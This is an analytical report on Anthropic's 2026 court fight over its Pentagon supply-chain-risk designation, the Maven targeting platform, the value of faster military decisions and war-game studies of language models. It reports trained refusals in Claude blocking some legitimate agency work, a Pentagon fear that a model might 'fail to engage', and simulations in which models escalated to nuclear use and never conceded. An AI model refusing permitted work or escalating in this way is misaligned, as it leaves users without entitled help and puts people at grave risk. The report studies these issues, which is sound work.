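Anthropic argues that it kept two narrow limits, which the Pentagon had worked under since it began using Claude, and that the government punished the company for defending them in public. The counterintelligence agency granted the Top Secret clearance while both limits were in force. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's work to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

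Anthropic also denies that it could interfere with an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the evidence on this point undisputed. Once Anthropic has handed over a model, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Anthropic cannot patch a model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the new model on prompts that imitate real work, and the Pentagon decides whether to use it.

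The government changed its position on the risk of Anthropic interfering with Claude during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he wrote only about the risk in new versions of Claude. Government lawyers later said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

Anthropic's claim of retaliation rests largely on what officials wrote. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth accused it of arrogance, and Michael listed its conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. The ban on commercial activity also went far beyond military systems. Under it, a company that made boots for the army could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised this.

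Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is weaker evidence for Anthropic than it looks, because a buyer with a single supplier can reasonably see that supplier as both essential to national security and a danger to it. The court saw a contradiction in treating the company as one and then, a week later, as the other. Michael's email of 4 March is harder to reconcile with a real suspicion of sabotage, since signing a contract would not have made a company he suspected of that safe. The email makes sense if he feared only that the two limits would cause refusals, because a contract without them would have helped.

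### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two statutes. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic brought its challenge under the older law in a trial court in California.

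| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may exclude a supplier | The defence secretary | Executive agencies |
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extraction of data or other manipulation |
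| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the older law, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It decided that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". From then on Anthropic could sell to other agencies but not for use in Pentagon contracts.

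In her final ruling, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) calls a major victory for the company, Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. She also found the procedure defective. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he did not do so in his six identical letters. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

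Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She rejected one of the company's claims, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a note by the American law firm Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority's reading of "otherwise manipulate" was also important. Anthropic says in a later petition, quoted by The Vanguard USA, that the majority took the phrase to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the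 statute covers what a supplier does to a model, whatever the supplier's motive.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes the evidence that the majority relied on. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The company had also disagreed with the Pentagon over whether the contract barred a use of Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was willing to enforce its contract limits through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

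The evidence of refusals is thin. Steptoe writes that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose case the government cited in California. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that trained refusals can block legitimate government work, but not how often Claude Gov refused, which a commander would need to know.

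The two courts also described the disagreement over the operation differently, though they may not have meant the same one. According to Steptoe's account of the appeal, Anthropic said a potential operation would break the terms of use. Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Such a disagreement could still worry a military planner. The majority required only a reasonable concern, so it did not need strong proof of a refusal.

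Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it does not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

### Where the courts disagree

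The two rulings can both be right about what the statutes mean. Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' notes, points out that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it. One statute refers to "an adversary" and the other to "any person", which is broader, so the same conduct can fall under the second but not the first.

The technical findings are also compatible. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access or change a model after handing it over, and the D.C. Circuit majority considered what the company can do in training. They disagree about whether tests can catch a problem that begins in training. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that the Pentagon tests each new model thoroughly. However, the Pentagon's main test manual for AI excludes generative models, and no set of prompts can cover every situation in a war, so the majority's worry is not absurd.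 The same worry applies to every other frontier model the Pentagon uses, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and that the company's public advocacy played no part. Lin found that the advocacy was a substantial motive and that the refusal alone would not have led to these measures. Her case covered the social media orders as well as a designation, which explains part of the difference, but the same people made both designations on the same day.

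A government filing in California weakens the majority's account. In it, the government said the Pentagon was concerned that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the terms on 27 February. If so, refusing them cannot fully explain the exclusion. In the majority's favour, the two sides had long disagreed about AI policy before the designation, and Hegseth acted only when the negotiations failed.

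The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard its reply before acting, since it had shown no emergency. The D.C. Circuit accepted notice given after the government had acted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical reading of the decision, notes that the court pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped a required step but considered the error harmless, because an earlier reply would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Under this reasoning, the right to reply gives a supplier the least protection when an official has already decided, even though the supplier especially needs it then.

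On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

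Requests for the full court to rehear a case usually fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the novelty of the issues. As of 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

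In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Mondaq advises contractors that they need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that the ban covers only work on the contract. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order that a general exclusion requires by mid-October.

### What it cost to rely on one model

How quickly different agencies dropped Claude roughly indicates how deeply the Pentagon depended on it. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. For these agencies, Claude was mostly a tool that staff could stop using. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into classified systems, gave itself 180 days to stop using it.

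That period ran out on 1 September. On 10 September, after 189 days, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven and other systems from the software company Palantir had moved "months ago". He did not say whether he was measuring systems, users or volume of work, and the last tenth may include the hardest cases.

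Michael had written in his memorandum that Anthropic was a "hostile party" running a black box, but the military kept using Claude for those six months. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. Either the danger was less urgent than Michael claimed, or the Pentagon accepted a serious danger because it had no other model ready, and both possibilities count against relying on one supplier.

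Contractors bore part of the cost. In a brief that Lin quotes, trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and products that companies had to re-engineer. One of Anthropic's partners switched to another model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

It is unclear whether the military also lost quality. Michael says that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find Grok faster than both. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no measurements. An unnamed official told Vincent that he gets as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, but he attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacks, not to its models. If Michael is right, the military lost mainly time and the effort spent switching.

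Michael now calls relying on a single supplier a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He asks what would have happened if that supplier had fallen behind its competitors. A second model would have helped with both that problem and the dispute. With two models on the same networks, Hegseth could have let Anthropic's contract lapse and moved the work, without needing the Defense Production Act or a designation to pressure the company. He would still have had to decide what to do about contractors that used Claude.

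A sole supplier normally has power over the buyer, but Anthropic did not get the terms it wanted. A government can threaten a supplier in ways that a commercial customer cannot. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin's injunction prevented much of that loss. The Pentagon needed more than six months to stop using Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic had offered to help with the transition.

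### What other suppliers can learn

Both courts accept that the Pentagon may refuse to buy a model because it dislikes the supplier's terms. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that insists on a limit also risks losing business from contractors that would have used its model in military work. Mondaq concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can count as "manipulation" if they threaten to disrupt the government's plans. Challenges to exclusions under the 2018 law go to the D.C. Circuit, so this reading will govern other suppliers' cases unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

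The reasoning could apply well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company becomes a supply-chain risk if it refuses to send employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider if it says it will cut off a customer that doesn't pay. A court could distinguish these cases, since the statute concerns information technology and the majority emphasised how opaque a trained model is, but suppliers have to plan before they know whether a court will do so.

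OpenAI's position shows that the outcome depends little on technical control. OpenAI runs its own filters, so it can intervene while the Pentagon is using its models, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. OpenAI is protected because it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. If it later refused a lawful request that the Pentagon considered essential, the government could make the same argument against it and would have better evidence of control.

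A supplier that still wants limits has a few options, all with drawbacks. It can put a limit in the contract and promise not to train it into the model. This addresses the fear that the model will refuse in combat, but the supplier then cannot enforce the limit or see whether the military respects it. It can train the model to refuse certain uses, tell the military exactly which ones, and let the military test the refusals before using the model. The military would then have fewer surprises but could still reject the model. Or the supplier can accept all lawful uses and ask Congress to change the law, which leaves the military free to use the model for anything currently lawful until Congress acts.

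Anthropic's limits were in place from the start, but the Pentagon demanded their removal after it had come to depend on the model, when both sides had the most to lose. A supplier will have a smaller dispute later if it and the Pentagon agree on what "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" mean, and on who decides doubtful cases, before its model goes onto a classified network. The supplier also needs enough other income to survive losing such a dispute. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's revenue grew during the spring, while Lin's injunction was in force. A start-up that sells mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's demand.

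## Maven Smart System and what militaries pay for faster decisions

The American military used Claude on classified networks largely through Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. Other companies' models have since replaced Claude there. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Officials praise it above all for speed, so it is a good case for asking what faster decisions are worth.

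### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform that came out of the project.

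If a drone films a row of trucks, Maven shows the video on the same map as satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each truck, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. If an officer selects the trucks as a target, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could hit them, ranked by time, distance and fuel. The strike request then goes up the chain of command in the same software, which analysts also use to assess the damage afterwards.

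Before Maven, staff did this work on eight or nine separate systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimates that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Connecting databases therefore accounts for much of the time Maven saves, and it does not require a frontier model.

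The language model works on material that other parts of the system have already collected and labelled. Palantir connects it through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. An analyst can ask in plain English about conditions on the battlefield, question uploaded documents or build an assistant that uses the unit's own information. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), says that language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections, help interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. In the example, the model might find that the same trucks appear at the same crossing before each attack and propose three responses, from which the commander would choose.

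An unnamed NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now fifty times faster. CSIS, which takes the figures from Manson's book, does not explain how the agency arrived at them.

### What the Pentagon pays Palantir

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year Maven contract with a ceiling of $480 million. That September the company won a separate five-year, $99.8 million contract to extend access to all the military services, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the first contract's ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s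 Maven contract* (2025) said a higher ceiling would make it quicker to buy licences later, and added, "No acquisition decisions have been made." If the Pentagon spent up to the new ceiling evenly over five years, it would pay about $255 million a year.

The Army signed a much larger agreement with Palantir on 31 July 2025. It merges 75 contracts into one and lets the Army and other parts of the Pentagon buy any of the company's commercial products for up to ten years. The U.S. Army (2025) says the contract's maximum value is $10 billion and that this is not a commitment to spend. Individual orders can be much smaller, such as a one-year Maven order from January 2026 worth up to $3.2 million, listed by HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The Army placed that order under the contract number that OrangeSlices AI's *US Army cuts out middle man, inks $10B Enterprise Service Agreement*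 (2025) gives for the $10 billion agreement.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is an approved programme with its own place in the budget, so Maven would no longer depend on experimental funding. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, says the decision locks in long-term use of Palantir's technology. By then every regional command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

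For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle-management platform. CSIS does not say how much would go to each. Even half the money would be more than four times the yearly average under the May 2025 ceiling.

The Pentagon has to pay for computing power as well as licences. James Mazol, its deputy under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference that computing power is one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. He wants Congress to fund secure government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal, with smaller units of computing equipment near the front.

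### Why the model is easier to replace than the platform

Maven exchanges text with a language model through a single connection, so another company's model can do the same job once the Pentagon has approved it for the network. Staff may have to rewrite some instructions and rebuild some assistants, but the maps, data feeds and approval steps stay the same.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that switching from Claude had no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, as replacements. Developers on the platform choose among them. Sankar also said that the freedom to switch models is driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he had a reason to make the change sound easy. The Pentagon's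 Emil Michael described it as harder, saying that models take a lot of work to integrate into classified systems and that he could not simply turn on a few others. Most of that work, however, went into getting a second model onto the network at all, and the Pentagon will not have to repeat all of it each time it changes supplier.

To replace Maven, the Pentagon would have to reconnect well over a hundred data sources, many with their own formats, rebuild access rules based on each user's role and clearance, and retrain over 100,000 people. The older tools are also disappearing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, as *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) first reported. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, he also said that getting authority to operate, which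 a replacement would also need, can take up to 18 months.

The same difference between models and platform appeared while soldiers were still developing Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps improved the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At least 21 companies took part. One contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped algorithm suppliers in 90-day cycles, and sometimes gave two suppliers the same task to compare them. At one stage, two companies also competed on the user interface. Palantir became the main supplier of the interface and workflow software, and went from one of many participants to joint lead contractor.

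In January 2026 the Army placed a $3.2 million order without competition because, according to HigherGov, the government believed only one company could supply the product. This is reliance on a single supplier, although no known clause obliges the Pentagon to stay with Palantir.

The Army's answer to the charge of lock-in, as Lynch (2026) explains in *Smarter Acquisition*, is that its enterprise contracts only fix prices and terms in advance, and that orders beyond the work they consolidated are open to competition. But she also notes that the Army can order without competition once officials approve a justification for using a single source. The January order shows how a platform's success can serve as that justification.

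Ownership of the data is a better protection. According to a Marine Corps message of October 2026, described in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, Maven is a government-owned, contractor-operated platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Pentagon. If so, Palantir cannot withhold the data from a competitor. The competitor would still have to write software that does what Maven does, and a later change would be more disruptive because the same message entitles Marines at every level to Maven accounts. Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on "any one model", but he made no such promise about platforms.

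### The argument for paying heavily

The best-known account of why speed matters comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of strategy. He described combat as a loop in which each side observes the situation, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. The faster side changes the situation before the slower side has finished responding. The slower side's action then fits circumstances that no longer exist, its next decision starts from a worse position, and its mistakes build up until it can hardly respond.

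On this account, the value of speed depends on the opponent's speed. Suppose an enemy launcher fires a missile and drives away 20 minutes later. A headquarters that cuts its response time from 60 minutes to 25 still can't hit the launcher, but one that gets from 25 minutes to 15 can. Most businesses benefit a little from each small gain in speed, whereas an army may benefit only once it is faster than its opponent. When two sides are nearly equal in speed, it can make sense to pay a very high price to save a few minutes.

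Some military losses are also permanent. A company can win back customers it lost to a quicker competitor, but later spending can't restore a ship's crew or, in some wars, the country's independence. A ministry may therefore treat speed as a form of insurance. A system that lowered the chance of a $100 billion loss by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion, not counting any lives saved.

In May 2026, Michael said that the Pentagon wanted "absolute decision superiority", according to TechSpot. That goal justifies a large price only if the software shortens the whole loop rather than just one step, the enemy is close enough in speed for the difference to matter, and the decisions stay at least as good. Boyd gave most weight to orientation, so a headquarters that acts quickly on a false picture has no advantage in his sense.

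### Reported gains and who measured them

Most of the public figures on speed come from people who build or sell the tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, gave two at a conference on 6 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that his team worked beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and built an AI agent for one of their cyber tasks. The team also built a tool that writes short incident reports for the White House's World Cup task force. Sankar has given figures for planning air strikes, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group, has given one for passing on target data. Of the figures below, only Probasco's comparison of targeting staff comes from an outside researcher.

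| Task | Before | After | Source of the figure | Accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a targeting cell | Over 2,000 staff | About 20 staff | Probasco | None |
| Cyber task, 101st Airborne | 100 hours | 15 hours | Hetrick, whose team built the tool | None |
| Incident report | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Hetrick, whose team built the tool | None |
| Planning 1,000 strikes in a day | 50 people, two weeks | One person, four hours | Sankar, whose company sells the tool | None |
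| Passing on target data | 12 hours | Under a minute | Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance | None |

Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. They concluded that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of a well-known American cell from the Iraq war that had over 2,000. However, the Army did not run the same task with and without Maven. The corps was firing at practice targets, while the older cell was fighting a war, and the corps also had two decades of other improvements in satellites, networks and weapons. Some of the reduction in staff surely comes from Maven, because staff without it had to collect data and request permissions by hand, but the comparison doesn't measure how much.

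Probasco's evidence also can't show what a frontier model adds, because it is about connected data and computer vision. She published before Palantir announced, in November 2024, that it would bring Claude to classified networks.

Her paper mentions accuracy but gives no figures. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. On other occasions they switched algorithms off because accuracy had dropped. In tests with published results, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's analysts. Maven was also less accurate outside desert terrain, which made up most of its training data. A tool like this can still be useful if it searches far more images than people could and people check what it finds, but any measure of its speed should include the time they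 spend checking.

Hetrick's figures are more recent and concern the kind of AI that the Pentagon now buys from frontier developers. He did not say how many times his team timed each task, or how often the officers had to correct the result. If a cyber officer finds a serious error in an analysis finished in 15 hours, fixing it may take many of the 85 hours saved. The incident reports were for officials coordinating security at a football tournament, so they are weak evidence about combat.

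Sankar has given different figures for how much faster planning has become. In October 2026 he said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, which is 84 times faster. In an interview quoted in Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech*, he said that planning took 50 people six months in the second Gulf War and one person two weeks for the Iran war, which is about 13 times faster. He may have been describing different tasks, but he showed no measurements for either.

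Other claims have the same weakness. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* says that new tools cut the life cycle of a target "from days to minutes", but gives no test to support this. The claims also cover different intervals. A figure of under a minute for sending a target's coordinates to a gun, for example, leaves out the time someone took to establish that the target was real.

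### What one faster step does to the whole cycle

Hetrick's cyber task became about 6.7 times faster. The gain for a headquarters depends on what else it has to do before it can act. Suppose the 100-hour task is part of a 300-hour planning cycle whose steps happen one after another. If the task now takes 15 hours and the other 200 hours stay the same, the cycle falls to 215 hours, which makes it about 1.4 times faster.

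Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is one third and *s* is about 6.7. Even a tool that did the task instantly would leave 200 hours, making the cycle 1.5 times faster. If officers spent 20 hours checking the agent's work, the cycle would take 235 hours and be only about 1.3 times faster. If another team spent the same 100 hours on something else the commander needed, speeding up the agent's task would not shorten the cycle.

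A gain of 1.4 times can still decide a battle. It would let the headquarters overtake an opponent with a 250-hour cycle. Against an opponent who needs 200 hours, the headquarters would still be too slow, and against one who needs 350 it was already fast enough. A ministry therefore can't judge what Hetrick's tool is worth from his numbers alone.

A platform such as Maven can save more time than single tools because it can shorten many steps at once. If every step in the example became 6.7 times faster, the cycle would take 45 hours. But some steps don't depend on software. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what had been possible before Maven. Stanley says they struck 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or about a third of the opening rate. They may have had fewer targets left worth hitting. But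 Stanley also asked, at the conference Harper covered, whether American supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years. If a military has only enough missiles for 300 strikes a day, a staff that can already plan 1,000 gains little from planning faster.

### Spending compared with the companies' revenue

The Pentagon has so far paid frontier developers less than might be expected if speed can decide wars. Anthropic's contract of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, it would have equalled only about 0.3 per cent of that figure.

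The Pentagon could buy the models for much less than it may have been willing to pay, because four developers were competing for its business and copies cost them little to supply. The low price therefore doesn't prove that it places little value on the models. It pays more for the Maven platform, which would be harder to leave because Palantir has no obvious competitor inside the system. Maven's contract ceiling alone averages more per year than one developer's contract allows in total.

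A government that wanted exclusive use of a developer's best model would have to replace most of the developer's income. At an annual rate of $65 billion, that income is 325 times the Pentagon's ceiling. Keeping the model only from rival states would cost far less, especially if the developer already sells little there. Under the contracts that are publicly known, no ministry has yet paid a frontier developer for even this narrower restriction.

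### Faster mistakes

The main objection to buying faster decisions is that they leave less time to notice errors. Army leaders told Probasco that they hoped Maven would let a unit make 1,000 good decisions on targets in an hour, including decisions not to strike. With 20 people in the cell, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Sankar's lone planner, with four hours for 1,000 strikes, has about 14 seconds for each. Nobody can read through the evidence on a building in that time, although analysts may have vetted many of the targets days before, and other people approve them.

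The number of errors also grows with the number of strikes. If one target in a hundred is wrong, a force that hits 100 targets a day makes one mistake, and a force that hits 1,000 makes ten. The faster force would have to cut its error rate by 90% to do no more harm than before. CSIS believes Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no error rates from before or after Maven was introduced.

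The worst known case that may involve Maven is the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Democracy Now! reported over 170 dead, mainly children, and said the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven's AI before the strike. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Sankar called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, thought human error likely and referred to the official report, which had not yet appeared. Palantir says it has since added AI agents to check a step in the process that the company does not run. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike.

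Until the official report appears, the case does not prove that AI caused the error. Sankar's explanation doesn't clear the platform either, because relying too much on a machine is a human error that a faster machine can make more likely.

Supporters of Maven can answer that faster work leaves more time for checking. If analysts really spent 97 per cent of their hours collecting data, a platform that halved this work would give them about 17 times as long for analysis. A headquarters can use the saved hours to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Officials have advertised the increase in strikes, with figures such as 13,000 targets in 38 days, but have published nothing comparable about more careful examination.

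### War games with language models

A language model that helps write a commander's options could also affect how a crisis develops. Researchers have tested this by having models play the leaders of rival states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament of 21 simulated nuclear crises between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in all.

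The models led two nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-taking leader. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers that would have shown their rank. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was informed.

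| Share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini chose it deliberately once. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

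The games with deadlines bear most directly on decision speed. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 played cautiously, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game. In one crisis it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the next. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold.

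A deadline in these games meant that the side behind at the end would lose permanently. It did not give the models less time to think, so Payne did not directly test faster decisions. He also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to separate from the rest of the story. Still, commanders tend to want quick advice when they believe time is running out, and GPT-5.2, one of the three models, changed its behaviour completely when it faced a deadline. An officer who knew it only from calm conditions would have been badly prepared for that change.

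Earlier experiments had similar results. In 2024 Rivera and co-authors found that several language models of the time tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. That year Lamparth and co-authors gave models and American national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. That comparison matters because Payne's own tournament had no human players. His percentages are high compared with history, since no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but people who know they are playing a game may also take risks they would avoid in a real crisis.

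The Pentagon can reasonably answer all these studies by saying that it does not let language models lead countries. In the experiments, a model has the authority of a head of state and nobody can overrule it. In Maven, it searches documents, summarises reports and suggests courses of action to officers who have superiors, lawyers and standing orders. A model that would start a nuclear war in a game may still be safe for summarising maintenance records. Newsmax reports that Palantir says people select and approve every target. Sankar describes targeting as a process, not a choice that AI makes.

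The reply is convincing for summaries and searches but less so for courses of action. Payne's models never proposed making a concession, and a model with the same tendency might never suggest one to a general. The general could still think of one, but a staff that values speed will often choose from the model's list. How much this matters depends on how long people have to consider the list and whether they know what the model tends to omit. An experiment could measure this by giving officers the same crisis, with and without a model's suggestions and under short and long time limits, and comparing their decisions. This would be much closer to how militaries use these models than a contest between simulated presidents.

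## The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 and the time left for testing

The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). But an experiment that compares officers' decisions with and without a model's suggestions would take months to prepare and run. The 30-day target comes from the department's AI strategy, a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, in which he describes military AI as a race and orders every part of the department to become "AI-first".

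### What Hegseth ordered

The strategy launches seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil. Others are closer to combat. Agent Network, for example, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, up to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the chief technology officer.

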